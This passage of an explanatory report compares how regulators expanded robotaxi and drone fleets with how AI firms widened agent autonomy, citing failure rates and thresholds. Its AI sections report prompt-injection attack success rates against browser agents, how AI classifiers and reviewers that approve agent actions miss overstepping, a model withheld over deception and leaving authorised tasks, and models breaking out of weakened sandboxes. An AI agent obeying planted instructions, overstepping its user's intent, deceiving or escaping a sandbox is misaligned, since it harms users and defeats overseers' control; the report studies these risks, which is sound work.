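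For the August 2023 step, CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) checked whether Cruise's revised passenger plan was complete and reasonable. It set no maximum rate of crashes, blocked roads or any other harm.

### The objections before August 2023

San Francisco's transport agencies had protested in January. Between 29 May and 31 December 2022, people had called 911 about 92 cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly, and most of the cars were Cruise's. Some had blocked buses and trams. Others had obstructed a fire engine on its way to an emergency, run over a fire hose or driven into an emergency scene.

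The city asked the commission to define measures of readiness and publish the results for at least 30 days before any expansion. It also wanted to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to expand the fleet only in fixed increments. Los Angeles's transport department wanted uniform performance standards first, and the California Transit Association also asked for step-by-step limits on fleet size. Another 39 organisations and individuals supported Cruise, including groups for blind people and wheelchair users who expected the service to make them more independent.

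The commission's staff ruled that the city's arguments were not valid grounds for a protest, because a protest may not reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on policy. Cruise argued that the DMV was responsible for the cars' technical performance and the city for traffic enforcement. These were reasonable readings of the procedure, but they left nobody responsible for deciding whether the number of blocked fire engines was acceptable. The staff did describe such interference as hazardous for first responders, and SFMTA, the city's transport agency, quoted that description in its comments on the draft decision.

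By 7 August, San Francisco had received reports of almost 600 incidents since driverless operations began, which it thought was a fraction of the true number (City and County of San Francisco, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023). Three days later the commission approved the expansion by three votes to one. One commissioner in the majority said there wasn't yet data to compare the cars with human drivers (CPUC, 2023).

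Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) explains that before the vote, Cruise and its rival Waymo could already give unpaid driverless rides in the city at any hour. The decision let them charge for those rides, which gave them a reason to run many more. San Francisco (2023) asked the commission to put the decision on hold, objecting that it set no limit on fleet size. Cruise was by then running about 100 driverless cars by day and 300 by night, and the night fleet was ten times the 30 cars in its first driverless fare permit. If each car blocked the road as often as before, a fleet ten times as large would cause ten times as many blockages.

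The day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach neighbourhood and caused a large traffic jam, California Globe reported. Many cars failed at once, a kind of failure that a record from a few cars could easily miss. A week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night, and Cruise agreed.

### Why California suspended Cruise

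On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise first showed officials a video that ended before the car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor connection, and hadn't pointed out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

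Both the evidence and the limits were flawed. The commission's evidence concerned passengers, but the people most at risk were outside the car. The city's reports were better evidence, and they supported a limit on fleet size that nobody imposed. They still wouldn't have predicted the October crash, in which a car moved when it should have stayed still, because they were mostly about cars stopping when they shouldn't have.

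More driving would probably not have revealed the fault in time. Cruise passed a million driverless miles in February 2023. If a crash like this occurs once in 5 million miles, there is an 82% chance of seeing none in a million miles. A limit on scope would have been a better safeguard. Regulators could have treated pulling over after a collision as a separate action and required the car to stay still until a person had confirmed that nobody was underneath. Testers could also have staged the situation with a dummy.

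The suspension also depended on who controlled the evidence. An approver who sees only what the applicant chooses to show can't tell whether the record is complete. California's 2026 rules require the car to keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, which the DMV can request, but in the October crash the crucial seconds came after the collision. The new rules cover the other failures better. A safety case must describe what the vehicle does after a crash, and a report of a stuck car must state whether others from the same company were stuck within 50 metres.

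### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, expanded for longer without losing its permits. In February 2022 it was allowed to charge for rides with a safety driver at up to 65 miles per hour in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) then allowed paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo tried driverless freeway trips with its own employees before opening them to the public in November 2025. A year later it was giving more than half a million rides a week.

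Waymo has also published how it decides that its cars are ready. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into hardware, driving behaviour and operations. Waymo tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Before a new deployment, staff review all the results together and look for risks specific to the proposed domain. This is sensible because a good record in one place may not hold in another. But Waymo publishes no pass marks, so an outsider can't tell how strong the evidence was for freeways.

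Waymo's overall record is very good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That many miles give a fairly precise rate for injury crashes. However, Waymo did the analysis itself, and it changed its software and service areas while the miles accumulated.

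On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another appeared to try to drive around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to stop them entering freeway construction zones, but the problem came back.

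Waymo then paused freeway rides across the United States. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The pause was the second of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

An average can hide a problem like this. Suppose that 5% of a company's miles are on freeways, and that human drivers have the same injury crash rate there as in cities. If the company's cars have twice the human rate on freeways but 92% fewer injury crashes in cities, they still have about 82% fewer overall. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's freeway crash rate may be excellent, but the overall figure can't show whether it is. It shows even less about construction closures, which are only a small part of freeway driving.

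Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so an analysis of injury crashes would not have counted them. The DMV was right to act on near misses, because a car that enters a closed lane at speed could kill a road worker. Its rules define an imminent hazard as a condition likely enough to cause severe injury that waiting for an investigation would be too dangerous. This standard rightly requires less evidence than granting a permit does.

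One argument against the ban is that if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on most freeway trips, some passengers will now take a more dangerous ride. The DMV limited this risk by restricting only freeway driving and leaving the city service running.

The ban stays in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, but the DMV has not announced a numerical standard for this. The department should count closures rather than miles, because a car can drive thousands of miles without meeting a closure. If Waymo's cars met 299 different closures, with a safety driver aboard, and entered none, the upper bound on the rate of entry would be 1%. If three cars meet the same closure, it should count once. Even 1% may be too high for a fleet that passes many closures a day, so Waymo should probably also block entry with something that does not depend on the car's own perception,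 such as a live map of closed lanes.

### A national cap on exempted vehicles

US federal law limits the volume of driverless vehicles that don't meet federal safety standards. Those standards assume a human driver, and a company that wants to build a car that doesn't meet them, such as one without a steering wheel, can apply for an exemption. The usual exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months and lasts up to two years. General Motors and Cruise applied for one in February 2022 for a vehicle without a steering wheel or brake pedal, and later dropped the project.

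A cap like this limits the total harm even when nobody knows the failure rate. Suppose each exempted car drives 60,000 miles a year. A company's 2,500 cars would cover 150 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would cause about 1.6 deaths. If the new cars were ten times as deadly, about 16 people would die in a year with the cap in place. That would be terrible, but an unlimited release could kill far more.

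The cap's weakness is that it depends on the vehicle's equipment, not on who is driving. Waymo could put nearly 4,000 cars on the road because the cars still had steering wheels, even though no human was using them.

In early 2026, a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act in Congress proposed raising the cap to 90,000. By the same arithmetic, that many cars would cover 5.4 billion miles a year, and if they were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would kill about 590 people. Several smaller increases, each tied to the record so far, would keep most of the cap's protection, which a single increase this large gives up. In May, Sidley described the bill as still before Congress, with uncertain prospects. The bill would also stop states from restricting automated driving systems whose manufacturers had developed a safety case, which could override California's mileage minimums.

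### Drone fleets and population density

In August 2025 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, proposed a rule called Part 108 that ties the strictness of approval to volume. Drone pilots in the United States must normally keep the aircraft in sight, and a company that wants to fly further needs individual permission. Part 108 would set standard terms for these longer flights. The FAA reopened part of the proposal for comment in early 2026. The figures here come from the proposal, so an operator should check them against the current text.

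A delivery company could get a permit fairly easily for up to 100 active drones, each weighing no more than 110 pounds with its load. To fly more, or to fly over the most densely populated areas, it would need a certificate. For that, the FAA would examine the company more closely and require a formal system for finding and managing safety risks.

Using both measures makes sense because the risk depends on the two together. The expected number of people hit by falling drones is roughly proportional to the product of the number of flights, the chance that a flight fails, and the number of people underneath. A hundred drones over a city can therefore be as dangerous as a thousand over suburbs with a tenth of the population density. The threshold of 100 is still a judgement rather than a figure derived from a measured failure rate, and a fleet of 100 could double its risk by making twice as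 many flights a day.

The retailer could write a similar rule for its refund agent, counting refunds instead of copies to avoid that loophole. The service manager might approve up to 1,000 refunds a day from the US shop. More than that, or any refunds from a second country, would need the finance director's approval and a new audit.

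## How AI companies have decided to give agents more autonomy

Companies that sell software agents mostly decide for themselves when to give the agents more autonomy and explain the decision afterwards, whereas driverless-car companies need a permit before they expand. Agent companies may publish some of their criteria in advance, but outsiders have to infer the rest from what the companies released, to whom, and what evidence they gave at the time.

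### Criteria published in advance

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. It says Anthropic expects to give AI systems more autonomy as its trust in their values and behaviour grows. It links this to better tools for verification and communication, but does not specify a test, failure rate or length of track record that would justify this trust.

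This fits the document's approach, which generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. That approach is defensible for training a model, which will encounter situations that no rule covers. It is much less useful for deciding whether to loosen a limit, because two managers could read the same test results and disagree about whether trust had increased.

The companies' more definite thresholds mostly concern dangerous capabilities. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as "critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. This means the model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The classification led OpenAI to slow the release to add safety tests, then give the model to a limited set of organisations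 before its other paying customers.

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind similarly commits to reviewing a safety case before it launches a model that has reached one of its "critical capability levels". For the levels that concern AI research, it extends the review to large-scale use inside the company.

Thresholds of this kind mark the point at which a model could do exceptional damage. They don't specify how much evidence an agent needs before it may pay refunds, and a model far below all of them can still delete a customer's database. The product releases are more informative about that kind of decision.

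### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. The agent could read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's own browser. The trial moved the agent onto the open web, where any page might contain planted instructions.

Anthropic had run 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. The agent acted autonomously in these tests, whereas by default the pilot's users had to confirm high-risk actions such as purchases. For the pilot, Anthropic also blocked financial sites and looked for testers whose work wasn't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but it didn't say how close.

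Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without complete protection. Anthropic's caps on users and actions partly address his concern because they limited the damage while the failure rate was high.

Anthropic took the second step in November 2025, when it opened the agent to all Max subscribers. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* credits the decision partly to better test results with a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time, which Anthropic still described as a meaningful risk. That rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 11.2%, because Anthropic had changed the test. The new one used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment.

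In 2026 Anthropic made Claude in Chrome available on every paid plan and let it act without approval for each step. By then no attack in the original test succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, so the company replaced that test with a harder one that used attacks from professional testers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that with all safeguards on, none of these attacks succeeded against three of the four models named. Against the fourth, Claude Fable 5, 0.3% succeeded, all in low-severity scenarios.

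When Anthropic ran the harder test on Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, 16.7% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded. The earlier 1% figure had therefore depended heavily on which attacks the testers knew about. The 0.3% figure may prove just as optimistic once attackers find new methods, and so may the rate of under 0.08% that Anthropic reports for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, against a combination of known techniques.

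Even when the attack success rate really falls, the number of successful attacks can rise if the number of users grows enough. Suppose each user meets one attack a year. With 1,000 users and an 11.2% success rate, 112 attacks succeed each year. At 0.3%, the same number succeed once there are about 37,000 users. Anthropic published a rate at each step but no limit on the number of successful attacks it would accept.

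### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally needed its user's approval before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier makes most of those approval decisions, so the agent can do more without a person's approval and run for longer.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that users had stopped reading permission requests. It first reported that users approved 93% of them, and later 97%. A clearer sign of inattention is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests, as Anthropic reported in August. A quarter of interactive sessions also began with permission checks switched off, and almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approved some commands.

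For the first version, Anthropic published three measurements:

- Of 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.
- Of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, it missed 5.7%.
- Of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, it missed 17%.

The last figure matters most because auto mode exists mainly to prevent overstepping. It is also the least certain. Nine misses in 52 cases give an upper bound of about 28% on the miss rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

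Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for Team plan customers and advised them to use it in isolated environments. At the time, Anthropic considered auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed each action carefully.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got a prompt offering to switch. The change therefore mainly affected users who had been approving actions by hand, the group for whom the benefit had been in doubt.

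The new evidence for including them was the study in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic's standard was that auto mode should be at least as safe as an average user clicking through the prompts. None of its other product cases comes as close to setting a pass mark, and the comparison is sensible if careless approval is the real alternative. But the standard is low, since a classifier that blocked only 14% of dangerous commands would have beaten the testers. Anthropic also published the standard together with the results, so readers can't tell whether it was set before the results were known.

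Data from real use showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways. The percentages also don't account for how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If the system flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall.

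Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier. Anthropic strengthened it using some of the successful attacks, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate across all attacks, seen and unseen, fell from 12% to 7%. Keeping some attacks secret is good practice because a company can otherwise improve its score by fixing only the examples it was given.

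Auto mode also has a written rule for reducing the agent's autonomy again: after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking its user. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing harmless work would reach 20 blocked actions only after about 5,000 actions, so the rule should rarely interrupt legitimate work.

In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans. The figures it published in August were for Claude Code. It had separate test results for the browser, but office work also involves emails, contracts and customer records, and success at blocking dangerous shell commands is only indirect evidence of how well auto mode handles those. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

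### Codex and Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can edit chosen files and run local commands. In its default mode, it asks the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. In Full Access mode, the software does not enforce these restrictions. In April 2026, OpenAI added a third mode, Auto-review, in which a second AI agent decides whether to allow each request to leave the sandbox.

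OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that only the reviewer of eligible requests changes, while the main agent keeps the same sandbox and the same limits on files and network access. This makes the change easier to assess than one that also gives the agent new tools.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on use at OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

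Auto-review approved about 99% of the requests that users had approved, which was one measure of its usability. This shows that the reviewer will rarely block requests that users would approve, but like any agreement rate, the figure is weak evidence of safety.

OpenAI tested Auto-review's safety mainly on artificial cases, because dangerous actions were too rare in its own records. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. In tests with planted instructions, it denied 99.3% of attempts in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when OpenAI also counted destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

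If Auto-review also catches 90.3% of real overstepping, and all seven denials in the example were correct, it would let through about 0.75 dangerous requests per 10,000 actions. That may mean one mistake every few weeks for a single developer, but 75 a day for a company whose agents take a million actions daily. The real rate could be worse, because Anthropic's classifier missed three times the share of real overstepping that it missed of artificial data theft, though these were also different kinds of harm.

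OpenAI concluded that the results gave it "enough confidence" to use Auto-review internally, where it soon accounted for most of the work done in the Codex desktop app. Trębacz and colleagues don't say what results would have counted as a pass, and they published the results about a week after the public release. They acknowledge that testers had found ways to mislead the reviewer and that it isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately conceals its aims.

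An outside test gave a less favourable result. Trajectory Labs tried planted instructions on Codex that had all failed against auto mode. With Auto-review on, 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 19.03% in Full Access mode. Anthropic commissioned the test, which left out both companies' browser safeguards, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. But the attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, which if anything should have favoured OpenAI's. A customer choosing between the two products would need a test of the current versions that neither company had paid for.

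### Dots and the order of subscription tiers

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that keep working between conversations. Each has its own cloud computer and can use the accounts its owner connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that owners can write for their Dots and a separate check that runs before a Dot acts.

| Date | Who could use Dots |
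|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | Adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans; Pro excluded the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK and Switzerland; off by default for Enterprise customers |
| November | Selected Plus subscribers as well, as a test |
| 2 December | Plus subscribers worldwide, including the EEA, the UK and Switzerland; on by default for Enterprise customers |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the second from Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026), and the third from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Pro costs at least $100 a month and Plus costs $20.

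The order of release mostly followed the cost of computing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that only Pro subscribers could have Dots at first because Dots needed a lot of computing power and a limited release would help everyone learn how people used them. In December OpenAI credited more efficient models for the expansion. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, it also told reporters that work with Pro users had made Dots more reliable and capable. OpenAI cited a cost comparison from its own test of everyday tasks, such as ordering groceries, but Forlini's report of the briefing contains no rate of harmful actions or safety threshold.

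A high price limits exposure, so a serious fault in October would have reached fewer people than it would now. But a high price doesn't select the users best suited to a trial. Somebody who pays $100 a month may connect more valuable accounts than somebody who pays $20. OpenAI also described its Pro users as eager early adopters, so their experience may be a poor guide to how beginners will fare. The November test with Plus subscribers was more relevant to the decision.

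The models also changed during the trial. Dots started on GPT-6 Astra. In the following weeks OpenAI began sending some tasks to cheaper models, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol about two weeks before the expansion. Part of the Pro users' record therefore comes from a different agent than the one Plus subscribers received.

OpenAI also loosened several limits at almost the same time. Besides the new users and countries, Dots gained the ability to sign in to websites with saved passwords, and OpenAI plans to give them their own email addresses, which could bring in messages from strangers. If harmful actions become more common, it will be hard to tell which change caused the increase. OpenAI kept one important limit. It says that before a Dot pays through ChatGPT's Wallet, the user sees the merchant, items and total, and must authorise the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan.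 Plus subscribers in the United States got Wallet under the same condition.

Google used price in a similar way. It gave its browser agent, Project Mariner, to a small group of testers in December 2024. In May 2025 it extended access to US subscribers paying about $250 a month, who could run up to ten tasks at once. Anthropic also released its browser agent to an expensive plan first, but it published attack rates at each expansion and cited them as a reason for expanding. Anthropic's access tiers followed safety evidence more closely than the tiers for Dots did.

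Default settings are a better sign of a company's caution than price. OpenAI and Anthropic moved more slowly with large organisations, which have the most to lose. Dots was initially switched off for Enterprise customers, and in August Anthropic kept auto mode optional for them so that their administrators could review it. Individual subscribers, who have no security department, got the new default first.

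### Holding a model back

Less than a day before Dots appeared, news broke that OpenAI had delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). OpenAI had planned to release it in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Dots launched on the older GPT-6 Astra instead.

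This is the clearest case of a company refusing to widen an agent's use because of a model's behavior rather than its capability. OpenAI later released two other GPT-6.1 models, Sol and Terra, which suggests that it treats safety evidence as applying to one model rather than a whole series. But outsiders can't tell from "fell short of standards" what the standards were. To judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra deserved its release in November, they would need to know that and how both models scored.

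Anthropic has published figures for a closely related behaviour. It placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives these rates:

| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
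| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, and it matters because Mythos 5 was among the models that broke into real systems during cyber tests. Whether 3.1% is low enough depends on how often an agent meets such an opening. An agent that met 100 openings would go through at least one about 96% of the time, if the chances were independent. Mythos 5.2 also often suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic rated the model's overall risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but the 3.1% supports that rating only where the real sandbox has few openings.

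Companies also decide how much autonomy to give the agents they use internally. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

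Unlike most of the criteria in these cases, the 14-day rule is easy to check and hard to bend. But it sets a length of time rather than a standard of evidence. Fourteen days without a serious incident are compatible with a long-run rate of incidents on as many as 19% of days, and a fault that appears only in long research projects might not show up at all. The wait will be most useful if Anthropic uses it to run tests with a stated pass mark and extends it whenever a model fails.

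### What outsiders were able to check

The most thorough outside check so far examined how AI affected Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. METR, which had access to internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

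In its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company had understated the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Both organisations therefore considered the acceleration serious, but they differed on how much of it had already happened.

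Readers can't settle the question themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers, which is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement and on Anthropic's willingness to give METR access. METR's disagreement with the August report is some reassurance that the access was real, since a reviewer who saw only favourable material would have had little to object to.

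AI companies could publish their criteria while keeping their results secret. Anthropic could publish in advance what speed-up would meet its threshold, and OpenAI could publish the alignment score a model needs, without giving competitors anything useful for training. An outside reviewer could then confirm in one sentence whether the model had passed.

### The cases compared

In every case below, the company that wanted to expand the agent's use also set the standard and decided whether the evidence met it. Users and administrators could sometimes refuse the change.

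| Case | Limit affected | Evidence published | Threshold | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's browser agent, 2025–26 | Environment, then volume and scope of action | Attack success of 11.2%, then about 1%, then 0–0.3%, on changing tests | "Much closer to zero" | Anthropic; users can keep manual approval |
| Claude Code's auto mode as default, August 2026 | Scope of action and time unsupervised | Blocked 89% of dangerous commands, against 13.6% for testers | At least as safe as an average user | Anthropic; users and administrators can switch it off |
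| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Scope of action and time unsupervised | Denied 90.3% of artificial overstepping | None stated | OpenAI; users choose the mode |
| Dots for Plus subscribers, December 2026 | Mainly volume; also environment and scope of action | Use by Pro subscribers; lower computing costs | None reported | OpenAI; users choose which accounts to connect |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Volume: a few organisations first | Cyber capability tests | "Critical" capability level | OpenAI |
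| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release withheld | Poor results in alignment tests | Company standards | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Release of a new model | Left a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | Overall risk rated low | Anthropic |
| New Claude models in capabilities research | Scope of internal use | None required by the waiting rule | 14 days | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind models at critical capability levels | Launch, and large-scale internal use for AI research | A safety case | Named capability levels | Google DeepMind |
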